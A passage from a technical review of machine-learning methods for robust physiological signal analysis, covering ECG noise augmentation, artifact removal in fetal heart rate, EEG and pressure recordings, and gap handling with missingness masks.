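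A data augmentation method can help with one diagnosis and hurt another. *Data Augmentation for Electrocardiograms* (2022) reports that the same masking method improved detection of right ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's lower right chamber, but worsened detection of atrial fibrillation.

### Detecting a weak heart from one noisy lead

Khunte and colleagues tested noise augmentation on networks that detect left ventricular systolic dysfunction, in which the heart's main pumping chamber ejects less than 40% of its blood with each beat. Doctors normally need an ultrasound scan to find this condition. The researchers used 385,601 ECGs from 116,210 patients at Yale New Haven Hospital, each recorded within 15 days of an ultrasound. About 15% of the ECGs came from patients with the condition. The networks received only lead I, the lead that a smartwatch records.

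The researchers trained a standard network on the original recordings and a noise-adapted network on corrupted ones. They generated five minutes of Gaussian noise and filtered it into four bands: 3 to 12 Hz to imitate tremor, 12 to 50 Hz for slower muscle activity, 50 to 100 Hz for poor electrode contact, and 100 to 150 Hz for faster muscle activity. The upper two bands also cover mains interference. Each time an ECG came up in training, the program chose a band, a ten-second segment of its noise, and a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.5, 0.75, 1 or 1.25.

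These ratios are not in decibels. Khunte and colleagues describe 0.5 as twice as much noise as signal but give no formula. It equals −3 dB if they compared powers and −6 dB if they compared amplitudes. Both are much noisier than the 5 to 10 dB that Venton and colleagues used.

The test noise came from other sources. Three of the four noises were the stress-test recordings. The fourth came from a 30-second ECG recorded with a KardiaMobile, a portable device. The researchers split that ECG into its frequency components, chose an amplitude cutoff by hand and kept the components below it as noise. They then added each noise to the test ECGs, using the same piece of noise for both networks.

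| Noise added to the test ECGs (SNR 0.5) | AUROC, standard | AUROC, noise-adapted | Specificity, standard | Specificity, noise-adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.895 | 0.896 | 0.688 | 0.676 |
| Portable device | 0.723 | 0.871 | 0.132 | 0.523 |
| Electrode motion | 0.792 | 0.858 | 0.079 | 0.395 |
| Muscle activity | 0.807 | 0.871 | 0.210 | 0.608 |
| Baseline wander | 0.802 | 0.883 | 0.158 | 0.634 |

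The networks performed equally well on clean recordings. With portable-device noise, the standard network's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.72, while the adapted network's fell only to 0.87. The adapted network also performed better with each of the other noises and with mixtures of two. It performed well even with baseline wander, which is mostly slower than 3 Hz and therefore below all four training bands, so it had learned something more general than ignoring four frequency ranges.

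Khunte and colleagues also recorded the 320 numbers that each network computes just before its final score, for 1,000 ECGs with and without noise. Noise shifted these numbers less in the adapted network than in the standard one. Under baseline wander, the average shift was 0.36 in the adapted network and 0.52 in the standard network, on a scale where 1 is the full range of distances.

### What a fixed threshold does to these results

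Noise barely changed the adapted network's AUROC but lowered its specificity a good deal. The researchers set each network's threshold to detect 90% of the sick patients in clean validation recordings and used the same threshold in the noisy tests.

If 1,000 people take the test and 950 do not have the condition, the standard network, with a specificity of 0.688 on clean recordings, gives 950 × 0.312, or about 296, false alarms. With portable-device noise, its specificity is 0.132 and it gives about 825. The adapted network's false alarms rise from about 308 to about 453. Noise augmentation therefore prevents most of the extra false alarms, but the adapted network's false alarms still rise by almost half, while its AUROC falls by only 0.025.

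Noise made both networks more likely to raise an alert for everyone. The standard network's sensitivity rose from 0.91 to 0.97 because it flagged nearly every recording. Many sick patients still scored higher than healthy ones, but the alert threshold was now too low. The type of noise that lowers AUROC more can even be the less damaging one. The standard network had a higher AUROC with electrode motion than with portable-device noise, but its specificity was lower, and about 875 of the 950 healthy people would get a false alarm. With the adapted network, about 575 would.

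A developer could instead choose the threshold on noisy validation data. Lim and colleagues, for example, considered only thresholds that met the required sensitivity under heavy compression artifact, picked the one with the best specificity, and used it in every test. However, a threshold high enough for noisy recordings can miss sick patients whose recordings are clean, so developers have to check it on both kinds of recording.

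### Wearable recordings with real artifacts

Lai and colleagues trained a network on recordings that already contained artifacts. They collected 658,486 fifteen-second ECGs from a wearable 12-lead device, and cardiologists labeled 164,538 of them with 60 diagnostic terms. The team first trained the network on the unlabeled recordings with self-supervised learning, which needs no diagnoses. The network received several altered versions of each ECG and learned to produce similar numerical representations for them and different ones for other ECGs. The team then trained it on the labeled recordings.

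The researchers measured how much self-supervised learning and augmentation each contributed. Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision at every level of sensitivity and, unlike AUROC, depends on how rare a condition is. The network scored 0.582 with neither method, 0.593 with self-supervised learning alone, 0.637 with augmentation alone, and 0.646 with both. The four augmentation operations produced most of the improvement, even though the self-supervised stage used half a million extra recordings.

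They then divided the 7,000 test ECGs by quality. Augmentation raised the area under the precision-recall curve by 4.9 percentage points on the 5,209 good recordings and by 7.1 points on the 1,791 poor ones, most of which had severe artifacts or loose electrodes. The larger gain on poor recordings is evidence of robustness, but the gain on good recordings was more than two-thirds as large, so most of the benefit had little to do with artifacts. Blanking out parts of a signal also keeps a network from memorizing its training examples, which helps on any new recording.

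Some details weaken the result. Lai and colleagues kept the version of each network with the lowest error on the test set, which probably made all the scores a little too high. They also used a quality-checking network to discard ECGs with no diagnostic value before classification. When they ran the system for two months on 12,521 newly uploaded ECGs, the average F1 fell from 0.575 to 0.468. The drop was partly because many conditions are rare in ordinary use, but the researchers found that the system made most of its mistakes on recordings with interference. They concluded that their simulated artifacts were far from enough.

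### Noise and missing leads together

In *TolerantECG*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025) trained a foundation model to handle both artifacts and missing leads, which often occur in the same recording. They used about 800,000 hospital ECGs, a "student" network and two "teacher" networks. The student receives eight badly corrupted versions of each ECG and two mildly corrupted ones, while each teacher receives only mildly corrupted ones. Training adjusts the student so that its output for a badly corrupted version matches a teacher's output for a mildly corrupted one. Each teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the teachers improve as the student does.

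One teacher model handles missing leads, and the student model is given ECGs with only one to six of the twelve leads. The other teacher handles noise from the stress test database, added at SNRs between −10 and 0 dB, so the noise has up to ten times the power of the signal. Training alternates between the two teachers. The student also learns to match each ECG to a written description of its diagnosis, but the teachers contributed more to the final performance.

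Nguyen and colleagues then adapted TolerantECG to a public collection of 21,837 ECGs with 71 possible labels. The model's average AUROC was 0.915 on the original recordings, 0.912 when noise covered about half of the leads, 0.903 when about half of the leads were missing, and 0.893 with both faults. ECG-FM, an earlier foundation model designed to handle missing leads, scored 0.874 on the original recordings and 0.861 with both faults. Missing leads lowered TolerantECG's AUROC more than noisy leads did, probably because a noisy lead still contains some information and the other leads can fill in the rest.

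Nguyen and colleagues adapted all the rival networks on the same corrupted recordings, so their comparison gives little evidence of how much noise augmentation itself helped. Noise lowered the scores of five rivals by only 0.005 to 0.024, although their earlier training had been quite different. This suggests that the shared final stage produced much of the robustness, but confirming it would require a version trained only on clean ECGs. The noise in training and testing also came from the same three half-hour recordings, as it did in Venton and colleagues' experiment.

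### Isolating the effect

Many papers do not test how much each augmentation contributes. For example, xECG had the best average score on BenchECG, a set of ten tasks that Lunelli and colleagues assembled, which includes ECGs recorded during hard exercise and pulse signals from wrist devices. Their main comparisons vary the type of network and the pretraining, but do not remove the augmentations one at a time. They also discarded the noisiest recordings before training. xECG's score could come from its roughly eight million training ECGs, or from a step in which the network learns to match recordings of the same patient made at different times. Those recordings differ in real ways, so they are a natural form of augmentation.

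Lim and colleagues tested the effect of removing augmentations, but only the three that add examples of rare rhythms. Without those, the system did not meet the required standard in any of its six main test conditions. They did not train a version without compression artifacts.

Studies that isolate simple operations report mixed results. *Assessing the Impact of Downsampled ECGs and Alternative Loss Functions* reports no significant improvement from adding random noise and baseline wander. In *Enhancing ECG-based heart age*, flipping or reversing the training signals did not improve a network that estimates a person's age from the ECG, and doing both increased its error. In *LiLAW* (2025), adding Gaussian noise to half of the training heartbeats raised accuracy to 96.8% but lowered AUROC to 0.991, so the network chose the right class more often but ranked the heartbeats less well. All those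 heartbeats came from a single patient's recording.

These results are weaker evidence against augmentation than they seem. If the test recordings are about as clean as the training ones, the test reveals little about how well a network copes with noise. There is also no reason to expect a benefit from flipped or reversed ECGs, since no wearable device records heartbeats backwards. The best evidence comes from Khunte and colleagues, who compared networks with and without augmentation on noisy recordings, and from Lai and colleagues, who did so on poor-quality ones. The wider literature is harder to use. *A Systematic Survey of Data Augmentation of ECG Signals for AI Applications* (Rahman, Rivolta and colleagues, 2023) catalogs the performance gains that papers reported over a decade, but a gain on an ordinary test set could come from better learning in general rather than from robustness.

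### The cost on clean recordings

Training on heavy noise could make a network worse at reading clean signals. If the noise completely hides the P waves, the network cannot learn anything about P waves from the recording's label. It can only move its score toward the average or memorize the recording.

In tests so far, training on corrupted signals has reduced performance on clean recordings only slightly, if at all. Khunte and colleagues trained a network with added noise that was usually at least as strong as the signal, and its AUROC on clean ECGs matched the standard network's. Its area under the precision-recall curve was slightly lower, at 0.46 against 0.48. At the chosen thresholds it would give about 12 more false alarms per 950 healthy people but would also find slightly more of the sick patients. Venton and colleagues' noise-trained networks did slightly worse on clean recordings,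 but they were trained on far fewer ECGs. Lai and colleagues' operations improved results on good recordings.

Developers can limit the drawbacks of training on corrupted signals by mixing clean and corrupted examples. *A Novel Data Augmentation Strategy for Robust Deep Learning Classification* (2025) joins the original signal and its altered versions into a single training example, so the network always trains on the clean one as well. Developers can also use milder noise. *ECG-Based Emotion Recognition Using Beat-Level Complementary Feature Fusion* gives a minimum signal-to-noise ratio of about 5 dB for finding heartbeats reliably and about 18 dB for analyzing the whole waveform, and adds noise at ratios between 10 and 30 dB. The method adds less noise to beats that already look unusual, to avoid hiding what makes them different.

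Researchers do not agree on how strong the noise in training should be. The heaviest noise in TolerantECG's training, at a signal-to-noise ratio of −10 dB, has 10,000 times the power of noise at 30 dB. The strength should depend on the task, because a network that only has to count heartbeats can learn from recordings that are too noisy for judging the ST segment.

### Noise that the network has never met

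Artificial noise may be too simple to represent real artifacts. Gaussian noise has the same statistical properties throughout a recording, while a patient who reaches for a glass and then lies still produces a short burst of noise. Khunte and colleagues partly address this concern, because training on Gaussian noise protected their network against recorded noise. But they added the recorded noise to hospital ECGs, and their portable-device noise came from 30 seconds of one recording. *From wrist to heart* describes a more direct test, in which researchers took a network trained on hospital ECGs and ran it on 24,808 recordings from the KardiaMobile itself.

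Lim and colleagues took more care than most to keep training and test noise apart. They used 40 recordings of chest compressions from patients in asystole, which contained almost nothing except the artifact. They put 32 into training, 4 into validation and 4 into testing, and no two came from the same patient. They divided the stress-test noise by time, using the first half of each channel for training and the second half for testing. The 464 test patients came from a defibrillator manufacturer and the training patients from public databases. They trained the system 15 times with different divisions of the data to see how much the results depended on chance.

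The system consists of three small networks. The first decides whether the rhythm needs a shock, and one of the other two checks the decision. For recordings without chest compressions, the American Heart Association requires a specificity above 99% for normal rhythm and above 95% for most other rhythms that need no shock. The system met both requirements when the compression artifact had the same power as the heart's signal (0 dB), even with other noise added. Its specificity was 99.2% to 99.4% for normal rhythm and 95.5% to 96.2% for the other rhythms. Some researchers divide the power of the heart's signal by that of the whole mixture instead of the artifact alone, which would put the same recording at about −3 dB.

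When the artifact had twice the power of the signal (−3 dB by Lim and colleagues' definition), the system failed both requirements in every condition. Specificity fell to between 98.4% and 98.7% for normal rhythm and to about 94% for the others. The training mixtures ranged from −6 to 0 dB, so a lack of training at this noise level does not explain the failure. The network may have been too small, or the compressions may have hidden information that no amount of training on the ECG alone can recover. Even at 0 dB, the system correctly withheld a shock in only 87% to 91% of asystole recordings, against a requirement of 95%, but this figure is very uncertain because the test included only nine patients with asystole.

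## Separating the signal from the interference before diagnosis

Training on corrupted signals makes one network more robust, but it does not help a doctor who reads the same trace or older software that applies fixed rules to it. In signal separation, or decoupling, a program instead splits the recording into the wanted signal and the interference and passes on only the signal. Where the interference has destroyed the signal, many programs also reconstruct it by estimating what it would have looked like.

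### The case for a clean trace

The Dawes-Redman system, the standard program for analyzing CTGs taken before labor, checks the fetal heart rate against fixed criteria for a healthy trace. It has no weights, so it can't be trained on noisy recordings. Without rewriting its rules, the only way to protect it from artifacts is to give it a cleaner trace.

*Model Capacity and the Limits of Reconstruction Metrics* (2026) partly supports this argument. Cleaning ECGs modestly improved diagnosis by simple models that rely on hand-designed measurements, such as the positions of the heartbeats. A deep network that read the ECG directly was already more accurate, and cleaning gave it no statistically supported gain. Cleaning therefore seems to help most when the diagnostic model cannot learn to ignore noise.

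Doctors can also inspect a cleaned trace. An obstetrician can lay it over the original and see what the program changed, whereas a wrong score from a noise-trained network doesn't show which artifact caused it. The training data are also easy to produce, because developers can add artifacts to clean recordings and use the originals as the correct answers, without needing diagnoses.

Conventional filters are not always good enough. *Enhancing AI-Based ECG Delineation with Deep Learning Denoising Techniques* (2026) describes a program that marks the waves of each heartbeat. The program made 187 errors on one noisy ECG. A standard filter produced a smoother trace but raised the count to 306, while a denoising network produced a rougher-looking trace with far fewer errors. This is a single example, but it suggests that a cleaned trace should not be judged by how smooth it looks.

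### Flagging what a network cannot reproduce

*DeepClean* (Edinburgh, Smielewski and colleagues, 2019) needs no examples of artifacts. It trains a variational autoencoder, a network made up of an encoder and a decoder, on arterial pressure recordings that are almost entirely clean, then treats whatever the network cannot reproduce as an artifact. The network takes ten seconds of pressure, or 1,250 samples, as input.

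1. The encoder compresses the samples into a few numbers, five in one version.
2. The decoder rebuilds all 1,250 samples from those five numbers.
3. During training, both halves change so that the rebuilt wave matches the original. Training also adds some randomness to the five numbers and penalizes unusual values, so that similar waves get similar numbers.
4. In use, the program computes the mean squared difference between the original and the rebuilt wave. It flags the window if the difference is larger than for 90% of the training windows.

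The network rebuilds the pressure wave from only five numbers, which are too few to describe every possible shape, so it uses them to describe how normal waves vary. They cannot describe the plateau that appears when a nurse flushes the line, so the rebuilt wave does not match it. The program then compares the original and rebuilt waves again in one-second segments, with a stricter threshold, to locate the artifact.

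Edinburgh and colleagues used almost six days of recordings from one intensive-care patient. Simple rules removed the 2.3% of the data that was grossly abnormal, and nobody had to label individual heartbeats. On 200 test windows, eight versions of the network averaged 92% sensitivity and 87% specificity. Principal component analysis, a simpler compression method, had only 46% sensitivity.

About two-thirds of the test windows contained artifacts, far more than in ordinary monitoring. If one window in twenty contained an artifact, the same sensitivity and specificity would give about 400 correct flags a day and about 1,070 false ones. The false flags matter if the program then replaces flagged stretches with rebuilt waves, as Edinburgh and colleagues suggest it could. They note that rebuilding works only if the five numbers fall within the range seen in training. Otherwise, the rebuilt wave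 does not resemble a real pressure wave.

The patient also had a regular heart rhythm. In atrial fibrillation, pressure waves vary in height and spacing, so a network trained only on regular ones may flag them as artifacts. Edinburgh and colleagues did not test arrhythmias, and they warn that mistaking a clinical event for an artifact could delay treatment.

*VAE-IF* (Haule, Piper and colleagues, 2023) does not need a clean training set. It trains a similar network on unfiltered minute-by-minute readings from children in intensive care, then uses an algorithm to pick out points that are easy to separate from the rest. Its sensitivity was comparable to that of models trained on expert labels. Because the method assumes that artifacts are unusual, it could also flag medical emergencies that produce unusual readings.

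### Choosing between the signal and the artifact

Yu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Embedding Decomposition for Artifacts Removal in EEG Signals*, built a network called DeepSeparator that can output either the brain signal or the artifact. An encoder turns the EEG into a long list of numbers. A decomposer then gives each number a weight between 0 and 1, with a high weight meaning the number belongs mostly to the brain signal. The user sets a switch to 0 for the signal or 1 for the artifact, and the network multiplies each number by the absolute difference between the switch and the weight. A decoder turns the result back into a trace.

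Suppose the encoder produces the number 10 and the decomposer gives it a weight of 0.9. The decoder receives 9 if the switch is set to 0, and it receives 1 if the switch is set to 1. The same weights therefore produce both outputs, and a neurologist can check the extracted artifact for brain activity that should have stayed in the signal.

Yu and colleagues trained the network to turn contaminated EEG into clean EEG and to leave clean EEG and pure artifacts unchanged. They made 50,000 contaminated examples by adding eye or muscle artifacts to two-second pieces of clean EEG, and kept 10,000 for testing. After cleaning, the correlation with the true EEG was 0.77 for eye artifacts and 0.73 for muscle artifacts.

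The remaining error was about 0.71 times the size of the true signal in both cases. A flat line would score exactly 1, so DeepSeparator did better than a flat line, but not by a wide margin. The three conventional methods it was compared with all did worse than a flat line. The test was hard, because Yu and colleagues computed decibels from amplitudes without the usual doubling, so their lowest level of −7 dB is −14 dB by the usual definition. It was easier in one respect, because they used all the artifact recordings in training, so the network had already seen the artifacts in the test examples.

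Yu and colleagues also cleaned a real EEG from a person listening to tones. Fifty milliseconds after a tone, the cleaned data showed weak activity in the left insula, a region involved in hearing. This activity did not appear in the raw data or after conventional cleaning. They regard it as a recovered brain response and may be right, but without a clean recording of the same moment, nobody can rule out that the network created it. They also acknowledge that the network tends to discard high frequencies, where muscle artifacts and some brain activity overlap.

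### Matching the correction to the artifact

CleanCTG, Wong and colleagues' system for fetal heart rate traces, identifies the type of artifact before correcting it. The detector takes one minute of heart rate along with the ten minutes that contain it, and gives a probability for each of five artifacts: halving, doubling, the mother's heart rate, gaps and isolated spikes. If a probability passes a threshold, the system applies the correction designed for that artifact.

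The system corrects halving and doubling by finding the affected seconds and multiplying their values by 2 or 0.5. The other three artifacts destroy the true rate, so a separate network for each one estimates the rate from the surrounding signal. A final layer then chooses, second by second, between the corrected values and the original.

The researchers started with 81,840 ten-minute segments that had no gaps or identifiable artifacts. They halved or doubled the heart rate in random stretches, inserted artificial maternal heart rates of 70 to 110 beats per minute, deleted samples and added spikes of 5 to 40 beats per minute. They corrupted up to half of each segment and often put gaps on either side of another artifact, as happens in real recordings. This produced 818,400 one-minute examples, 5% of which they kept for testing.

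Matching the correction to the artifact reduced the error. Replacing the arithmetic with networks raised the mean squared error on corrupted stretches to 2.4 times its original value, and using one general network for all five artifacts raised it to 2.6 times.

Detection was almost perfect on the injected artifacts, with an AUROC of 1.00 and a sensitivity of 99.9%. On the 10,190 minutes that clinicians labeled, the AUROC was 0.95, the sensitivity 83.4% and the specificity 94.2%. These are averages over the five artifacts, which differ a great deal. The last column of the table is calculated from the specificity and the number of minutes without the artifact.

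| Artifact | Minutes with it | Sensitivity | Specificity | Minutes wrongly flagged (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps | 2,601 | 95.9% | 99.8% | 13 |
| Mother's heart rate | 674 | 96.4% | 82.6% | 1,660 |
| Spikes | 405 | 33.6% | 90.8% | 900 |
| Doubling | 23 | 91.3% | 98.8% | 130 |
| Halving | 9 | 100% | 99.2% | 85 |

The detector missed two-thirds of the real spikes. For halving, a specificity of 99.2% still means about nine false flags for each real case. A false flag does not always change the trace, because the final layer can keep the original values. The researchers could not measure how often false flags changed the trace, because the real recordings have no clean version to compare with.

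The CleanCTG study then tested whether cleaning helped the Dawes-Redman system, using 933 one-hour recordings from pregnancies with either normal or adverse outcomes. The system first assesses a trace after ten minutes and then every two minutes until the trace meets its criteria for normality. With CleanCTG, specificity rose from 80.7% to 82.7%, while sensitivity stayed about the same (40.7% and 40.9%). The median time to a decision fell from 18 to 12 minutes, and the mean from 22.8 to 20.6 minutes.

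A shorter recording benefits both a busy clinic and the mother, but the gain in specificity is small. Two percentage points amount to at most 19 recordings, even if nearly all 933 came from normal pregnancies. Wong and colleagues also left out recordings in which any minute was more than half missing, so the test did not include the worst traces.

### When a rate of 70 is real

The right response to a recorded fetal heart rate of 70 beats per minute depends on its cause. If the monitor has halved a healthy rate of 140, doubling the reading restores the correct value. If the heart has really slowed to 70, far below the normal minimum of 110, the reading should be left alone, because doubling it would give 140, near the middle of the normal range, and hide the emergency. If the monitor has picked up the mother's pulse, the fetal rate is unknown and the reading should be replaced.

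The program has to rely on context. A counting error suddenly halves the rate, while a heart usually takes longer to slow down, so the detector reads ten minutes rather than one. Duration may also help, because no artificial artifact in the training data lasted more than 30 seconds and a dangerous slowing can last for minutes. However, a monitor that halves the rate for several minutes would be unlike anything in the training data.

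Wong and colleagues show one recording with a suspected slow heart rate that CleanCTG correctly left unchanged, but one example cannot establish how often it gets this right. The test on 933 recordings doesn't establish this either, because if halving was as rare there as in the labeled minutes, it affected only about 50 of roughly 56,000 minutes.

CleanCTG sometimes smooths away a brief rise in heart rate as if it were a spike. Such rises are a sign of health, so the Dawes-Redman system takes longer to classify the trace as normal, but the researchers found that the final decision did not change. Doubling a real rate of 70 is more dangerous because it could hide a baby in distress, so a monitor that used such corrections should mark every stretch it has multiplied and keep the original visible.

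### What reconstruction error does not measure

Researchers usually judge a cleaning program by its reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the cleaned signal and the true one. Wong and colleagues ran five other networks on the same recordings, so readers can compare this error with the clinical results.

| Cleaning method | Error on corrupted stretches (× 10⁻⁴) | Specificity | Sensitivity | Median minutes to decision |
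|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80.7% | 40.7% | 18 |
| CleanCTG | 2.74 | 82.7% | 40.9% | 12 |
| Conv-Transformer | 8.29 | 80.7% | 40.9% | 16 |
| TimesNet | 9.09 | 80.2% | 57.2% | 16 |
| MLP autoencoder | 9.69 | 60.6% | 71.9% | 22 |
| U-Net | 9.72 | 82.4% | 35.0% | 14 |
| PatchTST | 10.80 | 68.2% | 36.1% | 20 |

The MLP autoencoder and U-Net have almost the same error, but their sensitivities are 71.9% and 35.0%. U-Net altered the clean parts of the signal less than any other network and led to faster decisions than the raw data did, but it missed about six more of every hundred adverse outcomes than with no cleaning. TimesNet's error was more than three times CleanCTG's, but it raised sensitivity from 40.7% to 57.2% and lowered specificity by only half a point.

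A possible explanation is the shapes that these networks add. Wong and colleagues found that U-Net can create false accelerations, which would make a sick fetus look healthier, and that TimesNet can create downward spikes, which would make a trace look worse. But false downward spikes should also have lowered TimesNet's specificity, which barely fell. It is not clear why TimesNet did so well, and the result is worth repeating on other recordings.

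A small error can hide the loss of a feature needed for diagnosis. Suppose a P wave is shaped like half of a sine curve, 0.1 mV high and 0.1 seconds long, in a heartbeat of 0.8 seconds. Its average power over the beat is about 0.0006 mV². The power of the whole ECG in the earlier worked example was 0.04 mV², about 64 times as much. A program that erased every P wave and reproduced everything else perfectly would therefore achieve a signal-to-noise ratio of 18 dB. That is a good score, but missing P waves are one of the main signs of atrial fibrillation.

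In *Generative Modeling for Physiological Signals*, a review that mapped 256 studies, Bao, Kamavuako and Chatterjee (2026) also argue that a low reconstruction error is not enough if a program removes meaningful events. Their example is a heart-sound recording that becomes cleaner but less useful because the program has suppressed a murmur. They recommend checking wave shapes, frequencies, events and performance on the diagnostic task as well.

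### Training for the measurement as well as the waveform

Developers can add a second training goal if reconstruction error is a poor one on its own. Chiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Photoplethysmography Signal Denoising via Mamba Networks*, first trained a small network to estimate heart rate from PPG. They then froze its weights and trained a second network to remove noise, penalizing it when the cleaned signal gave the wrong heart rate. Training on waveform error alone left an average heart-rate error of 1.98 beats per minute. A term that rewards the right overall shape reduced it to 1.86, and the heart-rate penalty reduced it to 1.03. The waveform error also fell.

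Chiu and colleagues used as clean signals only windows with a rate between 40 and 150 beats per minute and limited variation between successive beats. This variation is often larger in atrial fibrillation, so the rule probably excluded many irregular rhythms from the clean examples. A network trained on these examples may make an irregular pulse more regular while still giving the correct average rate. Chiu and colleagues also describe splitting the overlapping windows, rather than the patients, between training and testing, so the test set may contain near-copies of training data.

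Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *A multitask Transformer-VAE framework for robust PPG denoising and atrial fibrillation screening*, trained one network both to clean the PPG signal and to detect atrial fibrillation. On recordings of atrial fibrillation, the rival network CycleGAN had a lower waveform error than theirs (0.57 against 0.66) but a higher error in the differences between successive beats (57 milliseconds against 46). The rival networks had smoothed out some of the irregularity that defines the disease. On normal rhythms, one rival had a slightly lower waveform error than Zhang and Yuan's network, but its heart-rate error was 12.0 beats per minute against 3.1.

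Learning to clean the signal also seems to have improved the diagnosis. On recordings from 35 intensive-care patients the network had not seen, its AUROC was 0.910, compared with 0.825 when Zhang and Yuan removed the cleaning part. A standard network that never learned to clean scored 0.861, so the gap may be partly due to the stripped-down version being weak. With only 35 patients, either advantage could shrink in a larger test.

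Wang, Yu and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence-Assistant Cardiotocography*, 2026) built the cleaning step into FHrCTG, a network that finds accelerations and decelerations in the fetal heart rate. They first hid one to three seconds of signal at a time in 558,412 unlabeled recordings and trained the network to fill in the missing values. They then trained it on 7,266 recordings that experts had reviewed. On 689 test recordings, it detected decelerations with 89.1% sensitivity and 87.8% specificity, and accelerations with 62.5% sensitivity and 92.0% specificity. These figures may be slightly optimistic, because they used the test recordings to choose how much a predicted event had to overlap a labeled one.

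Despite these results, Wang and colleagues report that gynecologists pointed out missed events and wrong diagnoses when the ultrasound signals contained interference. The researchers propose separating the signal from the artifacts more explicitly and adding randomly generated artifacts to the training data, which would combine this section's approach with noise augmentation. The failure is unsurprising, because filling a three-second gap is very different from recognizing that a believable heart rate belongs to the mother. Cleaning the signal inside the network also loses one of the main advantages of separation, because it produces no cleaned trace for a doctor to compare with the original.

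### Estimating the risk of a restoration

A cleaning program always produces a trace, even when noise has left no usable signal. *TrustFlow-ECG* (Kamel and Nadeem, 2026) uses two networks. The first estimates the correction that would turn a noisy ten-second ECG into a clean one and applies it in a single step. The second estimates how wrong the restored ECG is likely to be, using the noisy ECG, the restored ECG and the difference between them.

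To train the second network, Kamel and Nadeem added artifacts to clean ECGs and calculated a true risk for each example by combining four errors in the restored version: errors in the waveform, errors in its slopes, missed or extra heartbeats, and the error in heart rate. They then calibrated the predictions on separate recordings, replacing each predicted risk with the average risk observed at that level. This reduced the average gap between predicted and observed risk from 0.039 to 0.010.

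On 4,000 test windows from eight recordings, predicted risk had a rank correlation of 0.86 with true risk. When Kamel and Nadeem discarded the 20% of windows with the highest predicted risk, the average heart-rate error fell from 6.3 to 4.9 beats per minute, and the F1 score for finding heartbeats rose from 0.88 to 0.92. On a different ECG collection, without retraining, the rank correlation fell to 0.75.

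For anyone who plans to show cleaned traces to doctors, the most useful result is the comparison of the network's inputs. The rank correlation was 0.32 with only the restored ECG, 0.75 with only the noisy ECG, and 0.86 with both plus their difference. A restored trace therefore contains little evidence of its own reliability, and a doctor who sees only that trace may also struggle to judge it.

Kamel and Nadeem used simulated noise throughout, because calculating the true risk requires a clean reference. Their risk score has no term for P waves or the ST segment. By the calculation above, erasing every P wave would hardly change the score, so a low predicted risk supports a heart-rate reading more than a diagnosis that depends on small waves.

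### Erased and invented signs of disease

The main objection to cleaning is that it can remove signs of disease or create false ones. This happens partly because a network trained to minimize the average squared error learns to output the average of the clean signals that could lie behind a noisy one. Suppose noise hides the place where a P wave would be, and 90% of the training recordings have a 0.1 mV P wave there while the rest have none. If nothing else in the recording helps predict the wave, the output that minimizes the error is a 0.09 mV P wave for everyone. This slightly shrinks a healthy patient's P wave and adds a false one to the recording of a patient with atrial fibrillation.

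Two results support this concern. The ECG denoiser in *TFCDiff* (2025) preserved the overall shape of abnormal rhythms, but under extreme noise it distorted fibrillatory waves, the small ripples that replace P waves in atrial fibrillation. The reconstruction method that Lim and colleagues abandoned for defibrillators added organized waves to the ECGs of patients whose hearts had no electrical activity.

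Leaving the noise in also distorts the diagnosis, so the fair comparison is between diagnosis with and without cleaning. *DR-net-Mamba* (2026) reports such a comparison for ECG classifiers. Noise raised one network's sensitivity from 81.5% to 85.2% but cut its specificity from 86.3% to 69.7%. Among 1,000 healthy people, that means about 303 false alarms instead of 137. Cleaning partly reversed both changes. This is probably worthwhile in screening, where healthy people far outnumber sick ones, even though the classifier flags fewer sick patients than it did on the noisy recordings.

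On balance, the evidence favors cleaning noisy recordings that go to a doctor or a rule-based program, as long as the original stays available. The evidence for cleaning is weaker when the recordings go to a deep network that can learn from noisy data itself. Wong and colleagues' comparison is the most informative of these studies because it used real recordings and pregnancy outcomes. In that comparison, the Dawes-Redman system performed worse with some cleaning programs than with the raw signal, so the choice of program matters.

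Deciding what counts as a clean signal is also difficult. Delorme (2023) points out in *EEG is better left alone* that researchers have no agreed definition of an EEG artifact, so two experts may clean the same recording differently. Edinburgh and colleagues faced a similar problem with arterial pressure. A clot in the line flattens the wave, but a weak heartbeat can also remove its fine detail, and experts cannot always tell which has happened. A program learns these judgments from its training examples, so if developers leave irregular heartbeats out of the clean examples because they look untidy, it may not preserve them in a patient's signal.

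## Building models that work with missing data

Signal separation cannot recover data lost in a dropout, because there is no signal to separate. Any value a program fills in is an estimate, so some developers leave the gaps visible and design the diagnostic model to work with the data the sensor recorded.

The best argument against filling gaps with estimates is that a network gives an estimated heart rate of 120 the same weight as a measured one, even if the estimate is wrong. The estimate also adds no evidence about the patient, because the program computed it from the rest of the recording, which the network already has. Filling a gap may make the network's task easier to learn, but it hides the fact that the measurement was missing. A missingness mask, the extra input of ones and zeros that Boudet and colleagues used for fetal heart rates, preserves that information with almost no extra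 computation.

### One gap in a heart-rate series

In an invented example, a patient's monitor stores one heart rate a minute. It stores 116 in minute 1, 120 in minute 2, nothing in minutes 3 to 5, and 92 in minute 6. The average heart rate in the training data is 80.

| Method | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | Minute 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero filling | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average filling | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Carrying the last value forward | 120 | 120 | 120 |
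| Linear interpolation | 113 | 106 | 99 |
| Decay toward the average | 108 | 100 | 94 |

Filling a gap in heart rate data with zeros would literally mean that the heart had stopped, but if the data have been rescaled to an average of zero, it is the same as filling the gap with the average. Carrying the last value forward fills the three-minute gap with a fast heart rate that the monitor never recorded. Linear interpolation draws a straight line across the gap and needs the reading from minute 6 to do so, so a live monitor can't compute it during the gap.

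Learned imputation trains a network by hiding known values and having it estimate them from the remaining data. The network could, for example, use the patient's blood pressure in minutes 3 to 5 to estimate whether the heart rate was still high. None of the simple methods would show a jump in heart rate to 180 in minute 4. The network's estimates are usually more plausible than theirs, which also makes its mistakes harder to notice.

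The mask for this series is 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1. The network still needs a number in every cell, so it receives the mask alongside the filled values. The mask is accurate only if the device records its gaps correctly. If a monitor repeats the last heart rate before showing a gap, as Boudet and colleagues' monitors sometimes did, the mask marks every repeated value as a measurement.

### GRU-D, a network that lets old values fade

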